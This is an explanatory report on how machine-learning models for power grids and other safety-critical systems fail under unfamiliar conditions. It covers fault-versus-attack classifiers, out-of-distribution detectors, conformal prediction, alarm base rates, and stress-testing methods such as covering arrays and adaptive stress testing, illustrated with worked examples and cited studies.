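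The same researchers also found that variety in the training data mattered more than a close match to reality. They trained neural networks to set generators' output on two small grids, using three kinds of artificial demand data. Networks trained on unrealistic data, in which all demand rose and fell together, broke the grids' limits most. The best results came from varying demand at every bus independently, even though demand in the more realistic test cases moved in groups.

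Estimators that use a map of the grid have since performed well on new layouts. *Topology-Aware Graph Neural Network-based State Estimation for PMU-Unobservable Power Systems* (2025) reports that a graph network remained fairly accurate after layout changes that caused large errors in an ordinary neural network. It also performed well on a 2,000-bus model of Texas after the loss of one or two lines. The mathematical limit on how much its estimates can change depends on how many lines are disconnected, and an ice storm can disconnect many more than two.

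Another approach is to retrain the model each time the grid's layout changes. *Adaptive State Estimation Under Topological Uncertainty in Unobservable Primary Distribution Systems* (2026) describes a system for a local grid with 240 nodes and 84 possible layouts. One model identifies the present layout from sensor readings. When the layout changes, the system trains its state estimator further on 3,600 simulated cases for the new layout. This could work well after a broken line, but falsified readings might cause the system to misidentify the layout and retrain the estimator for the wrong one.

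False readings can do more damage than missing ones. Suppose 100 megawatts flow into a substation and leave on two lines, 60 on one and 40 on the other. If the reading of 40 is missing, the estimator can recover it by subtraction. If the sensor instead reports zero, the three readings no longer balance. An estimator that weights them equally and minimises squared changes will shift each by 13.3 megawatts, giving estimates of 86.7 in and 73.3 and 13.3 out, all of them wrong.

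*Power System Robust State Estimation As a Layer* (2025) tests this kind of error by setting every reading at 15% of the buses to zero. This did more harm on large grids. Doubling the share of readings with large random errors, from 15% to 30%, made the paper's learned estimators only slightly worse. An intruder's false readings may resemble neither pattern. If the readings in the example were 60 in, and 60 and zero out, they would balance, and the estimator would have no basis for correcting them.

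### Telling equipment faults from cyberattacks

Dispatchers respond differently to faults and attacks, though the symptoms can be much the same. They disconnect a line damaged by a fault, but they should stop trusting a reading falsified by an attack. In 2003, a computer worm made a safety display at the Davis-Besse nuclear plant inaccessible for five hours. In 2006, an equipment malfunction at Browns Ferry led operators to shut down a reactor manually. *Experimental Assessment of a Multi-Class AI/ML Architecture for Real-Time Characterization* (Dahm, Vasili and colleagues, 2025) notes that both events produced excessive network traffic and unresponsive devices.

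A classifier for a power grid or industrial control system receives measurements from the equipment, sometimes with network traffic data, and outputs the type of event. *The Wisdom of the Crowd* (Abukhousa, Afroz and colleagues, Georgia Tech, 2025) compared twelve models on a simulated local grid. The models received voltages and currents from two measuring points, 4,800 times a second, and chose among 18 labels: normal operation, 11 kinds of short circuit and 6 kinds of attack that falsified the scale or timing of readings.

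The researchers first trained and tested the models on samples split at random from one 22-second simulation. They then ran them on a new six-second stream with three short circuits and two attacks. On this stream, a model abstained whenever its highest probability, averaged over one cycle of the current, was below 0.6. The table shows five of the twelve models.

| Model | Accuracy in the first test | Share of the stream answered | Accuracy on events it answered |
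|---|---|---|---|
| Best neural network | 99.9% | 98.8% | 99.7% |
| Random forest | 99.9% | 48.7% | 100% |
| Gradient boosting | 99.9% | 95.7% | 99.6% |
| Support vector machine | 99.9% | 95.9% | 93.0% |
| Extra trees | 99.7% | 10.8% | 100% |

The random forest matched the neural network in the first test but made predictions for less than half of the stream. Events filled only one of the six seconds, so the forest must also have abstained during much of normal operation. According to the paper's abstract, only the neural networks kept making predictions reliably, but the paper's results show that gradient boosting did too.

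The random split probably made the first test too easy. Successive samples were about 0.2 milliseconds apart, so most test samples had near-copies in the training data. The stream was a fairer test, but all five of its events were of types the models had learned. One of them, a short circuit involving two lines and the ground, still reduced accuracy to around 40% for some models. Abukhousa and colleagues add that a change in the grid's layout or operating conditions would typically require retraining. The best neural network was also too slow, taking about 60 milliseconds on average when protective equipment needs an answer within 50.

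The events in the stream came one after another, so the test never combined a fault with an attack. These models could not have reported such a combination correctly, because their labels are mutually exclusive and the probabilities add up to 1. Suppose a short circuit occurs while an intruder is falsifying the current readings. If the model gives the fault a probability of 0.48 and the attack 0.46, it abstains, even though it has put the probability of an emergency at 0.94. If it gives them 0.75 and 0.20, it reports only the fault to the dispatchers.

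The simplest version of a widely used dataset from Mississippi State University and Oak Ridge National Laboratory has the same limitation. According to *Cyber-Physical Anomaly Detection in IoT-Enabled Smart Grids Using Machine Learning* (2026), it labels each of its 78,377 samples either "Attack" or "Natural", so a fault during an attack would have to get one label or the other. Because 71% of the samples are attacks, a program that labeled every sample "Attack" would be right 71% of the time.

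Designers could have the model make separate predictions, such as whether there is a fault and whether there is an attack, and allow both to be yes. This is simpler than adding a label for every combination, which would require 66 more labels in the Georgia Tech model just to cover each pairing of one fault with one attack.

### Test sets that combine faults and attacks

Some test sets include attacks that happen during emergencies. *QUT ZSS 2023 SV*, a collection of simulated substation data, includes attacks that occur during short circuits and disable or delay the equipment meant to respond. Wang's 148 scenarios in *FDI attacks on Sampled Values* each include normal operation, an emergency and one kind of attack, but the emergency and the attack may not overlap.

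Sandia National Laboratories built a classifier with separate outputs for cyber and physical disturbances and trained it on 32-second recordings from a simulated nine-bus grid (Hossain-McKenzie, Jacobs and colleagues, 2022, *Harmonized Automatic Relay Mitigation of Nefarious Intentional Events (HARMONIE)*). Of 600 recordings, 58 contained only a cyber disturbance that disrupted communications, 60 only a line outage, 38 both and 444 neither. The classifier made almost no errors on held-out recordings.

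Each held-out set would have contained only about eight of the combined recordings. Hossain-McKenzie and colleagues ran each simulation once and split the recordings at random, so training and test recordings could come from the same run. They warn against reading too much into the result. It shows that a classifier can report both disturbances, but not that it would recognise a combination absent from its training data.

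Dahm and colleagues used data from a working research reactor at Purdue University, a small example of operational technology, to test three classifiers. One detects abnormal reactor states, another detects excess traffic that is disrupting the network, and the third detects falsified readings. Together they can identify a malfunction that coincides with a network attack, and they did so correctly in 256 of 257 cases. However, the researchers' malfunction data was relabeled data that they had created to represent a cyberattack, so the classifiers never learned from a real malfunction.

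The researchers then combined a network attack with false readings in two channels that had not been falsified in the training data.

| Question | Errors on familiar events | Errors on the new combination |
|---|---|---|
| Is the reactor's state abnormal? | Missed 6 of 1,252 abnormal cases | Missed 361 of 1,540 |
| Is excess traffic disrupting the network? | None | None |
| Has someone falsified readings? | None | Answered yes in all 5,981 cases where the answer was no |

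The classifier for network traffic still worked perfectly, probably because excess traffic looks much the same whichever readings are false. The classifier for falsified readings gave a positive result every time, so its output was no longer informative. Its score for finding falsified readings was still perfect because it missed none. An operator would have known something was wrong with the network but might have blamed every equipment problem on false data.

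### Evidence from real emergencies

None of these experiments tested a deployed model during a real emergency. The attacks on Polish energy sites in December 2025 coincided with snowstorms, but their known effects do not include a wrong prediction by a machine-learning model, so they are not evidence of how one would have performed.

Simulation can combine events that would be too dangerous to create together on a working grid. The simulator behind the Pacific Northwest National Laboratory dataset *Nominal and adversarial synthetic PMU data for standard IEEE test systems* lets engineers switch faults, changes in demand and several kinds of cyberattack on or off separately. Unlike operators in a real emergency, they know the true state of the grid at every moment. They can also repeat an ice storm with and without false readings to measure how much harm the false readings add.

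A simulator contains only the connections its designers put into it. If simulated ice breaks power lines but never sensors, a model can pass every test and still fail when real ice breaks both. The people in a control room are also hard to simulate, such as a dispatcher who notices an odd forecast and overrides it. A utility also can't use a simulation to learn how often to expect a combined crisis. For example, about 6% of Sandia's recordings contained both disturbances because the researchers chose to include that many.

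## Can a model recognise that conditions are unfamiliar?

Software running alongside a model can detect many unfamiliar conditions, but every known method misses some. Detection also gives little indication of how wrong the model's answers have become.

Most detectors score how unusual each input looks and raise an alarm when the score passes a threshold. Engineers have to set the threshold using mainly familiar data, because they have no records of the next crisis. Researchers often grade detectors by AUROC, the probability that a random unfamiliar input scores higher than a random familiar one, which is 50% for a detector that guesses.

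### Confidence scores

A classifier gives each possible answer *k* a raw score *zₖ*, then converts the scores into probabilities with the softmax function:

pₖ = exp(zₖ) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ)

A model's confidence is the highest probability it assigns to any label. If the invented utility's fault detector gives "healthy" a score of 2 and "faulty" a score of 0, the detector is 88% confident that the reading is healthy. The utility could make the model abstain whenever its confidence is below 80%.

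A model's confidence can signal unfamiliar conditions only if it falls when errors become more likely. A model is well calibrated if its confidence matches its accuracy, so that 90% of the answers it gives with 90% confidence are right. In *Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?*, Ovadia, Nado and colleagues (2019) tested whether a model stays well calibrated when the data distribution shifts. They distorted photographs in 16 ways, each at five strengths, and found that every method they compared became less well calibrated as the distortion grew stronger. One method, temperature scaling, divides all the model's raw scores by a constant chosen on held-out data. It worked well on ordinary images but poorly on strongly distorted ones. On shifted data about advertisement clicks, it gave worse probabilities than no correction. When networks trained on handwritten digits were given images of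 letters, most methods still produced confident answers.

Softmax compares the known answers only with one another. If an unfamiliar reading doubles the fault detector's raw scores to 4 and 0, confidence rises from 88% to 98%, even if the reading looks nothing like one from a healthy sensor. *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (Li, Lu and colleagues, 2025) argues that no adjustment can fully repair this. A network that tells cats from dogs may confidently label an aeroplane as one of them, because it has learned only what separates the two animals. Li, Lu and colleagues tested 14 image classifiers with thresholds that accepted 95% of familiar images. On average, scores based on confidence also accepted more than 60% of unfamiliar images. Confidence was unusually low for familiar photographs that contained several objects, so a detector would often flag them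 as unfamiliar.

### Distance from the training data

Before a neural network produces an answer, it converts the input into a list of internal numbers called features. A detector can store the features of the training examples and measure how far a new input lies from them. A common measure is the Mahalanobis distance:

d = √[(v − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (v − μ)]

Here *v* holds the new input's features, *μ* holds their averages in training, and *Σ* describes how the features vary together. Suppose one feature follows temperature and another follows recent demand, with a correlation of −0.9. An evening 1.5 standard deviations colder than average, with demand 1.5 above average, has a distance of 1.5. If demand is instead 1.5 below average, the distance is 6.7, even though neither number is unusual on its own. Such a detector could therefore pick up the broken lines in the ice storm, provided the model receives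 up-to-date demand readings.

A distance detector can fail because a network learns features for its own task, and these may not distinguish an unfamiliar input from a familiar one. Li and colleagues trained a network on aeroplanes, cats and trucks, then showed it dogs. The detector's AUROC was about 54%, barely better than guessing, because dogs and cats had similar features. In larger networks, keeping only the most informative features raised AUROC by more than 10 points on average. But the best features for one set of unfamiliar images were poor for others, so engineers would need to know what the crisis looks like before choosing which features to keep.

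No single detector does best everywhere. In *SABRE* (2026), confidence scores did very well on natural photographs but worse than chance on images of tissue, rating familiar tissue as stranger than real outliers. Detectors based on how densely the training features cluster remained effective on tissue. *Level, Sharpness, and Corpus* (2026) reports that changing only the underlying model changed which detector did best in 7 of 13 settings. A vendor's benchmark score for image detectors is therefore weak evidence of how the same methods would do on substation readings.

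### Disagreement among models

Engineers can also train several models on the same records with different random seeds and compare their predictions. In ordinary weather, five demand forecasts might agree to within 20 megawatts. At −21 °C they might range from 1,600 to 2,300 megawatts, which would warn dispatchers that the records are not enough to determine demand at that temperature.

Ovadia and colleagues found that groups of networks, called ensembles, gave the most reliable uncertainty estimates on most of their tests, and that five networks provided most of the benefit. Ensembles still became less well calibrated as the test data moved further from the training data. They also fail to detect errors that all their members share. If no model has an input for broken lines, all five can produce similar forecasts that are far too high.

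More training data can weaken the warning. Li and colleagues experimented with a related method, which estimates the range of models that fit the data. As they added familiar examples, that range narrowed and the method got worse at detecting unfamiliar ones. Data from thousands more mild evenings could similarly bring the utility's five forecasts into agreement without adding any information about an ice storm.

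### Tests on batches of inputs

A group of inputs may look unusual even when each one looks ordinary on its own. One way to test for this is to train a separate classifier to tell recent inputs from older ones. If it does clearly better than guessing on inputs held out from its training, the data have changed. Other tests compare the two sets of inputs directly, or compare the model's predictions on them.

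Nguyen, Shui and colleagues (2025), in *Reliably Detecting Model Failures in Deployment Without Labels*, propose D3M, a batch test based on disagreement. It draws many slightly different versions of the model's last layer and records the largest share of a batch on which any one version disagrees with the main model. Repeating this on familiar batches shows how much disagreement is normal. D3M raises an alarm if the disagreement on a new batch exceeds 90% of those values. An older method, Detectron, trains models to disagree on the new inputs while still agreeing on the training data.

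The table gives the share of harmful shifts each method detected at a false-alarm rate of 10%. The shifts came from testing models on data from other hospitals.

| Method | Heart patients, batch of 10 | Heart patients, batch of 50 | Tissue slides, batch of 10 | Tissue slides, batch of 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feature distance | 11% | 66% | 16% | 89% |
| Ensemble | 13% | 64% | 14% | 82% |
| Separate classifier | 15% | 98% | 11% | 59% |
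| Detectron | 24% | 82% | 97% | 96% |
| D3M | 38% | 69% | 89% | 99% |

An alarm raised at random in 10% of cases would score 10%, so several of the methods did little better than chance with ten inputs. Batches of 50 usually improved the scores, but a utility with hourly data would need about two days to collect one, and the storm might be over by then. Thousands of sensors that report every few seconds would fill a batch much sooner. D3M's results on heart patients also varied widely between runs, with a standard deviation of 33 points for batches of 50.

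### Unfamiliar inputs and wrong answers

A model can be right on an unfamiliar input and wrong on a familiar one. In *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning*, Dario, Chenevier and colleagues (2026) therefore separate three kinds of monitor for a system that finds the runway in images from a landing aircraft. One applies fixed rules about operating conditions, such as whether the aircraft's position and angle suit a normal approach. Another compares properties of each image, such as brightness and the amount of edge detail, with those of the training images. The third examines the network's internal features for signs of a wrong answer. They score every monitor by how many of the network's wrong answers it blocks or lets through and how many right ones it rejects.

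A model can make errors without triggering an alarm, and an alarm can go off when the model is still accurate. The broken lines are an example of a missed error. If the model's only inputs are temperature and the calendar, those inputs don't change when the lines fall. *Understanding and Mitigating Representation Drift of Code Models under Software Distribution Shifts* (2026) reports a similar result for models that classify computer code. One shift badly reduced their performance, yet every detector's AUROC stayed below 59%.

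The COVID-19 pandemic provided a test of whether shift alarms indicate the size of the damage. *Diagnosing Conformal Prediction Failures Under Distribution Shift* (Lee, 2026) studied eight models that predict details of business orders, such as payment terms or the sales office. Three standard batch tests detected a shift for all eight, but the damage, measured as lost coverage, ranged from 0.1 to 77.1 percentage points and was almost unrelated to the size of the detected shift (rank correlations were at most 0.19).

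The tests were very sensitive here because they compared tens or hundreds of thousands of records, and one used a threshold of 0.002 for detecting a shift instead of the usual 0.1. A model's reliance on its most important input was a more useful indicator. It had a rank correlation of 0.85 with lost coverage across 16 tasks, including some from other fields. This relation held for boosted decision trees but was much weaker for neural networks.

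### Conformal prediction

Conformal prediction uses a model's past errors to put a range around each new prediction, with a guarantee about how often the ranges contain the true value. Suppose the utility's engineers keep nine winter evenings out of the model's training, and its forecasts for those evenings are off by 5, 10, 12, 18, 20, 25, 31, 40 and 50 megawatts. The engineers then report every new forecast as plus or minus 50 megawatts.

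If the tenth evening is like the other nine, its error is equally likely to take any place in the ranking of all ten. It is the largest only one time in ten, so the range contains true demand nine times in ten. The guarantee holds however good or bad the model is, though a bad model will get wide ranges. With *n* held-out errors and a target coverage of 1 − α, the range extends on each side by the error at this rank, counting from the smallest:

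r = ⌈(n + 1)(1 − α)⌉

The brackets mean rounding up. Here *r* is 10 × 0.9 = 9, the largest of the nine errors.

The argument requires the evenings to be exchangeable, meaning that every order of the ten is equally likely. *Non-exchangeable Conformal Prediction with Optimal Transport* (2025) warns that this condition is often violated, which can make the ranges misleading. The evening after the ice storm, when the forecast is 350 megawatts too high, is an extreme case. The nine errors contain no information about broken lines, so the range is still only plus or minus 50 megawatts.

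Even a valid guarantee holds only on average. Suppose the ranges contain true demand in 95% of ordinary hours but only 45% of icy ones. If a tenth of hours are icy, overall coverage is the promised 90%. If half are icy, it falls to 70%, although neither kind of hour has become harder to predict. *Conformal Prediction Adaptive to Unknown Subpopulation Shifts* (2025) describes this loss of coverage when hard cases become more common. *Pitfalls of Conformal Predictions for Medical Image Classification* (2025) found that changing only the frequency of the diagnoses was enough to break the guarantee.

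Conformal ranges often work well in ordinary energy forecasting. *Tail reliability in probabilistic electricity price forecasts* (2026) describes an early test in which conformal ranges with a 90% target contained 89.5–90.3% of actual electricity prices. Ranges from a standard statistical method contained 80.9%, but were narrower. Coverage can still vary from year to year. *Valid and Efficient Split Conformal Regression for Time Series* (2026) put 90% ranges around New York's day-ahead demand forecasts, and one method's coverage varied from 83.3% in 2016 to 93.4% in 2019.

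Ordinary conformal prediction needs at least 999 past errors to give a finite range with 99.9% coverage, because with fewer, the rank its formula requires is higher than the number of errors. *Extreme Conformal Prediction* (2025) instead estimates the largest errors with extreme value statistics. Its ranges stayed finite and had much better coverage than ordinary conformal ranges at targets above 95%.

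### Coverage under drift

For a classifier, conformal prediction gives a set of possible answers instead of a range. Shakhovska and colleagues used such sets to track their Telegram classifier, which predicts whether a message will be widely forwarded, as its data aged. They trained it on 2,400 messages from January and set a coverage target of 90%. Coverage fell from 93% in January to 82% in May. Confident wrong answers rose from 2% to 9%, proportionally faster than the overall error rate, which roughly doubled from 17% to 35%. The news changed gradually over those four months, so the result shows that coverage can decay without a sudden crisis, but not how far it would fall in one.

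A system can also adjust its ranges as outcomes arrive. Adaptive conformal prediction does this by updating the miss rate *αₜ* that it uses for the next range:

αₜ₊₁ = αₜ + γ(α − errₜ)

Here *errₜ* is 1 if the last range missed and 0 otherwise, and *γ* sets how fast *αₜ* adjusts. With α = 0.1 and γ = 0.05, a miss lowers *αₜ* by 0.045 and a success raises it by 0.005. Nine successes therefore cancel one miss, which keeps long-run coverage near 90%. Starting from 0.1, three misses in a row take *αₜ* below zero. The range then becomes infinitely wide, which amounts to abstention, but only after three wrong ranges.

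*Online Conformal Prediction via Universal Portfolio Algorithms* (2026) compared six online methods on half-hourly electricity demand in New South Wales. Coverage stayed between 92.7% and 95%, and each method's longest run of misses lasted between one and seven half-hours. One method's ranges had an infinite average width, although their median width was similar to the others'. In Lee's pandemic data, adaptation restored 48 to 72 percentage points of coverage in the three worst tasks. For one of those tasks, however, the sets grew to include 74–89% of the 459 possible answers, too many to be useful for choosing between them.

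All these adjustments depend on finding out the true answer soon. A utility learns actual demand within the hour if its meters still work, but it may not learn which sensors were faulty until technicians visit them.

### A monitor that needs no answers

Shakhovska and colleagues designed a monitor for cases where true answers arrive late or never. It combines three signals: how easily a separate classifier can tell new messages from January's, how much the model's reliance on each input has changed, and the model's average lack of confidence. Their month-by-month figures show the third signal, which equals the error rate implied by the model's own probabilities and so can be compared directly with the actual error.

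| Telegram classifier | January | February | March | April | May |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Error implied by confidence | 21% | 23% | 25% | 24% | 24% |
| Actual error | 13% | 24% | 28% | 31% | 35% |

In January the model was more accurate than its confidence implied. By May it was much less accurate, and the signal had been flat or falling since March. The signal's rank correlation with the actual error was 0.60 on Telegram and 0.90 on Reddit, where the researchers followed a similar classifier over five years. Each figure is based on only five periods, and five periods in random order would give a correlation of at least 0.60 about one time in six.

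The monitor was more useful for choosing which inputs to leave unanswered. When the Reddit classifier answered only the half of the posts with the lowest estimated risk, its error on those posts was 23.4%, compared with 32.4% on all posts, a reduction of 28%. On Telegram, the same policy cut error on the answered posts by 35%. The Reddit classifier's error on the other half of the posts must have been about 41%, so abstaining improves the overall result only if the fallback is right on more than about 59% of them. The fallback must also have time to handle half the cases.

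### The base-rate problem

Crises are so rare that even a good detector produces mostly false alarms. Suppose one hour in 10,000 is a crisis, and a detector catches 95% of crises with a false-alarm rate of 1%. In 10,000 hours, or about 14 months, it will catch the one crisis with a probability of 95% and raise 100 false alarms. Bayes' rule gives the chance that any particular alarm is real:

P(crisis | alarm) = (0.0001 × 0.95) / (0.0001 × 0.95 + 0.9999 × 0.01) ≈ 0.9%

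Many detectors are much worse than this. The confidence scores that Li and colleagues tested caught fewer than 40% of unfamiliar images with a false-alarm rate of 5%. At those rates, there would be at least 1,250 false alarms for every crisis caught. The comparison by Nguyen and colleagues used a false-alarm rate of 10%, which would produce 876 false alarms a year if one batch were checked every hour. They warn that small batches may cause alert fatigue, in which people stop responding to alarms.

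Raising the threshold cuts false alarms but makes the detector miss more crises. If the detector could still catch 95% of crises with a false-alarm rate of 0.01%, about half its alarms would be real. Requiring alarms in several successive hours also helps, but a harmless cause such as a public holiday can trigger the detector all day.

Other information can make the same alarm far more credible. Suppose that one in ten hours under an ice-storm warning is a crisis. An alarm during a warning then has a 91% chance of being real. The utility could respond fully to alarms during severe weather and make only a quick check at other times, but an attack on a calm day would then get only the quick check.

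### False readings and failed sensors

Sensor readings falsified to look like an ordinary January evening would defeat every method described so far. The fault detector's confidence would be high, and the features would lie close to the training data. Five models would agree because they all received the same readings, and a batch test would detect nothing unusual. Adding more detectors would not help if they used the same false readings.

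Tampering with the training data can be just as hard to detect. In an experiment by Shakhovska and colleagues, tampering raised the share of an attacker's messages that the classifier misclassified from 28% to 88%. Yet coverage stayed at 90%, and accuracy on similarly altered data rose from 73% to 89%. Their check on which inputs the model relied on rose from 0.10 to 0.18, still within the 0.20 limit for raising an alarm.

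Failed equipment causes a related problem, because a model can stay confident when its inputs have become meaningless. Shakhovska and colleagues combined two Reddit classifiers, one that used a post's text and one that used information about its author and community. After they corrupted the text, weighting each classifier by its confidence gave an error of 45%, the same as plain averaging. Weights that also reflected how far each source had drifted from its training data reduced the error to 31%, but raised the error on undamaged data from 23% to 25%. This approach also needs a good second source. When they corrupted the text from a Kyiv news channel, where the other data were a poor substitute, every method had an error of about 48%.

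A monitor may depend on equipment that the crisis has damaged. The rule-based monitor described by Dario and colleagues needs the aircraft's position and angle from separate sensors, and can't check the approach if those sensors fail. It also misses fog or noise that spoils only the camera image, because the aircraft's position is still normal. At the utility, a monitor on the same network as the substations could lose its readings, or its connection to the control room, in the same power cut. Dispatchers might then take the absence of alarms to mean that all is well. A partial remedy is to have the monitor send a regular signal and to treat a missing signal as an alarm.

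*Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (2025) recommends monitoring the sensors, the wider context and the flow of data as well as the model. A utility would benefit most from adding sources that an intruder in the substations does not control, such as customers' calls, the weather service, and meters on a neighbouring company's side of the connecting lines. If 5,000 customers report that their power is off while every reading is normal, the readings are probably wrong.

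### What an imperfect warning is worth

An alarm that is right 0.9% of the time can still be worth answering. Suppose it costs $1,000 to check an alarm and run extra generation for an hour, and an early warning of a real crisis prevents $2 million of damage. The expected benefit of answering one alarm is about 0.009 × $2 million, or $18,000, which is 18 times the cost. Over 10,000 hours, the utility would spend about $101,000 on checks and extra generation and prevent an average of $1.9 million of damage.

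The calculation assumes that dispatchers take the hundredth alarm as seriously as the first. If they have learned to ignore 19 alarms in 20, the average saving falls to $95,000. Dispatchers must also be able to do something useful in response, such as phoning a substation or holding more generation in reserve. If their only option is to switch the model off, a false alarm leaves them for an hour without a forecast that was probably fine.

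## How do stress tests find failures before a crisis?

A monitor can warn dispatchers only once a crisis has begun. In a stress test, engineers create the bad conditions, usually in a simulator, while there is still time to repair the model or plan around its weaknesses. Searches that learn from earlier runs have found failures that thousands of random runs missed, but they are limited to conditions that someone chose to simulate.

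### The steps of a stress test

A test of the invented utility's demand forecast might go like this:

1. The engineers list what the forecast depends on: temperature, ice on the lines, the share of homes with power, and readings that may be missing or false.
2. They set a range for each condition that goes well beyond the records, such as temperatures down to −30 °C and up to 60% of homes without power.
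3. They generate scenarios, each of which describes a complete and physically possible night.
4. They define failure before they run anything. Here it is a forecast that misses by more than 100 megawatts, the utility's reserve, without a warning.
5. They run the scenarios and save each one so that they can repeat it exactly.
6. They diagnose the failures by grouping those with a common cause.
7. They repair the model and test it again on fresh scenarios.

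Setting the ranges takes judgement. Avraam and colleagues allowed a margin for forecasting error in their simulated heatwave, because short-term forecasts of peak demand on New York's grid were off by 16% in 2020.

The way engineers generate scenarios also matters, because a storm damages many lines in one area, and a program that removes lines at random across a whole grid will rarely produce that pattern. In *Topological Machine Learning Methods for Power System Responses to Contingencies*, Bush, Chen and colleagues (2021) picked a random point on a synthetic grid and removed between 1% and 100% of the lines and transformers within a radius of up to 25 connections. They produced 281,273 solved cases, from single outages to the loss of a whole district.

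A careless definition of failure fills the results with cases that no model could have survived. Humeniuk, Hamdaqa and colleagues (2026), in *Dynasto*, tested two trained driving programs on a simulated motorway and counted a crash only if the other car had left a safe gap. For two cars that brake equally hard, their formula for the gap is:

d = (v₂² − v₁²) / 2a + v₂τ + d₀

Here *v₁* is the speed of the car in front, *v₂* is the speed of the car under test, *a* is the deceleration of both cars when braking (5 m/s²), *τ* is the reaction time (0.2 seconds) and *d₀* is a minimum gap of 5 metres. If both cars travel at 30 m/s, the safe gap is 11 metres. If the car in front travels at 25 m/s, the safe gap rises to 38.5 metres. A car that cuts in 20 metres ahead at 30 m/s is therefore a fair test. If it cuts in at that distance at 25 m/s, the gap is too short, and the researchers discard any crash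 that follows.

Grouping similar failures can make them easier to diagnose. Humeniuk and colleagues had about 200 distinct failures for each driving program. They grouped these by the order of events (a lane change, then braking, for example), which left about 12 patterns, few enough for an engineer to study by hand.

### Withholding a kind of event

Engineers can stress-test a model without a simulator by removing every example of one type of event from the training data, retraining the model and testing it on the removed events. The cyclone experiment used this method and exposed a failure that did not show up in average scores.

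Suppose the utility has records of 20 days of severe ice. The engineers test the forecast on each of those days after training it on three different selections of the data:

| Removed from training | Average error on ice days |
|---|---|
| Only the day being tested | 6% |
| The day being tested and 19 ordinary days | 6% |
| All 20 ice days | 18% |

The 12-point difference in these invented figures shows how much the forecast depends on earlier examples of ice. The middle row rules out the smaller amount of data as the cause. 18% is a better guide than 6% to how the forecast would do in another event the utility has never recorded, though still a rough one.

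The engineers should treat each ice storm as one example and remove the whole episode from the training data, since the day after a storm may have the same broken lines as the day of the storm. They should also repeat each training run with several random seeds, since the seed alone can change the result. Even then, the test evaluates the training method rather than the exact model used in the control room, which will have been trained on all 20 days.

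*PowerZooJax* (2026) provides similar ready-made tests for models that control equipment. Each test changes a physical condition between training and evaluation, such as raising demand, increasing a data centre's cooling load or reducing the capacity of its backup generators. Because these tests run in simulation, a utility can use them to prepare for events it has no records of, such as an ice storm with false readings, whereas tests that withhold real data can cover only what has already happened.

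### Combinatorial testing

Engineers who simulate combinations of conditions soon have too many to run. Ten conditions that can each be on or off have 2¹⁰ = 1,024 combinations, and each combination may need hundreds of simulated nights.

Combinatorial testing reduces the number by including every setting of every small group of conditions at least once. Four tests are enough to include every pair of settings for three conditions:

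| Test | Ice | Missing readings | False readings |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | off | off | off |
| 2 | off | on | on |
| 3 | on | off | on |
| 4 | on | on | off |

Any two columns contain all four possibilities: both off, both on, and each on without the other. Engineers call such a table a covering array. Running its tests will trigger any failure that depends on only one or two of the conditions. But no test has all three conditions on, so a failure that occurs only when all three are on would go unnoticed.

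The American standards agency NIST (2019) uses ten on/off conditions as a teaching example. They form 120 groups of three, each with eight possible settings, for a total of 960. Each test covers one setting from every group, so a few tests can cover many settings. LogiGear Magazine's *combinatorial software testing* prints an array of 13 tests that covers all 960. But any four conditions have 16 possible settings, so 13 tests must miss at least three of them.

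The method relies on most failures having few causes, and there is good evidence that this is true of ordinary software. NIST's studies from 1999 to 2004 found that one or two parameters cause most bugs, and that progressively fewer bugs involve three or more (Kuhn, Kacker and colleagues, 2016, *Combinatorial Testing for Cybersecurity and Reliability*). In four studies described in LogiGear Magazine, tests of three-way combinations found roughly 90% of bugs.

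Machine-learning models may not follow this pattern. *M3-Test* (Wan and Wang, 2026) tested models that answer questions about photographs. It degraded the photographs in five ways and the wording of the questions in five ways, each at four strengths, giving 40 single changes and 400 combinations for every question. One model correctly answered "black" when either the photograph was slightly blurred or the question had a few wrong characters, but it answered "brown" when both changes were made together.

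Two versions of Qwen, an open-weight model, passed the original test and all 40 single changes on 540 and 658 questions, respectively. They failed 29% and 26% of these questions under at least one combination of changes, although they failed fewer than 0.6% of the individual combined tests. The combined tests exposed more failures partly because there were ten times as many of them as single-change tests, which gave each model more chances to fail each question. About 90% of the failures recurred when Wan and Wang repeated those tests, so they were not mainly due to random variation between runs.

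Testing only the worst conditions also missed some failures. Among questions that passed all 25 combinations at full strength, 14% and 11% still failed under a milder combination. The researchers had generated each strength separately, so a heavily altered question did not contain all the typing errors in its lightly altered version. Similarly, grid engineers who test the loss of six lines in the north of a region do not learn what happens after losing two in the south.

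Wan and Wang had run every combination, so they could calculate how many of the vulnerable questions an engineer would find with only 25 tests per question.

| How the engineer chooses the 25 tests | Found, Qwen2.5-VL | Found, Qwen3-VL |
|---|---|---|
| At random | 43% | 44% |
| Covering array for pairs | 53% | 57% |
| Strongest changes first | 65% | 68% |
| Combinations that most often broke other models | 80% | 80% |

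The arrays did better than chance but worse than starting with the strongest changes. They covered every pair of settings among four factors (the type and strength of each change), but failures tended to require a particular setting of all four. The success of the last method suggests that a utility should keep its old test results and start with the combinations that made last year's forecast fail. However, Wan and Wang tested fairly small models on blurred pictures and typing errors, so their percentages would not apply to a control room.

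Testers can also save effort by predicting the results of larger combinations of stresses. Three conditions at six levels each, including "none", require 216 tests: one with no stress, 15 with one stress, 75 with two and 125 with all three. If the stresses act independently and the model is right 90%, 80% and 70% of the time under each alone, it should be right 0.9 × 0.8 × 0.7 = 50.4% of the time under all three. *TestifAI* (Arif, Botoeva and Hartung, 2026) avoids assuming independence by training a second model on the results of the tests with one and two stresses to predict the rest. On five image and text tasks, the second model's overall accuracy estimates for three or four stresses were off by less than 7%, and the method needed 60–80% fewer model runs. Because these estimates are averages over many combinations, they could miss a single combination that makes the tested model fail badly.

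Engineers can also check the coverage of a test set they built another way. *WM-Cov* (2026) scores a set of simulated drives by the share of single conditions and the share of pairs of conditions that appear in it. A set of hundreds of nearly identical crashes would get a low score.

### Adaptive stress testing

A list of on/off settings leaves out timing. A sensor that fails at 17:00 may do no harm unless a second one fails at 18:00. If ten conditions can switch on or off every hour, one day has more than 10⁷² possible sequences.

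Of all the sequences that end in failure, adaptive stress testing looks for the most likely one. Its objective is:

maximise ∏ p(xₜ | sₜ) over x₀, …, x_T₋₁, subject to s_T ∈ E

At each step *t*, *sₜ* is the state of the simulation and *xₜ* is a disturbance, such as a gust of wind or a broken sensor. *p(xₜ | sₜ)* is the probability of that disturbance in that state, or the probability density if disturbances are continuous. The product is the likelihood of the whole sequence. *E* is the set of states that count as failure, and *T* is the last step.

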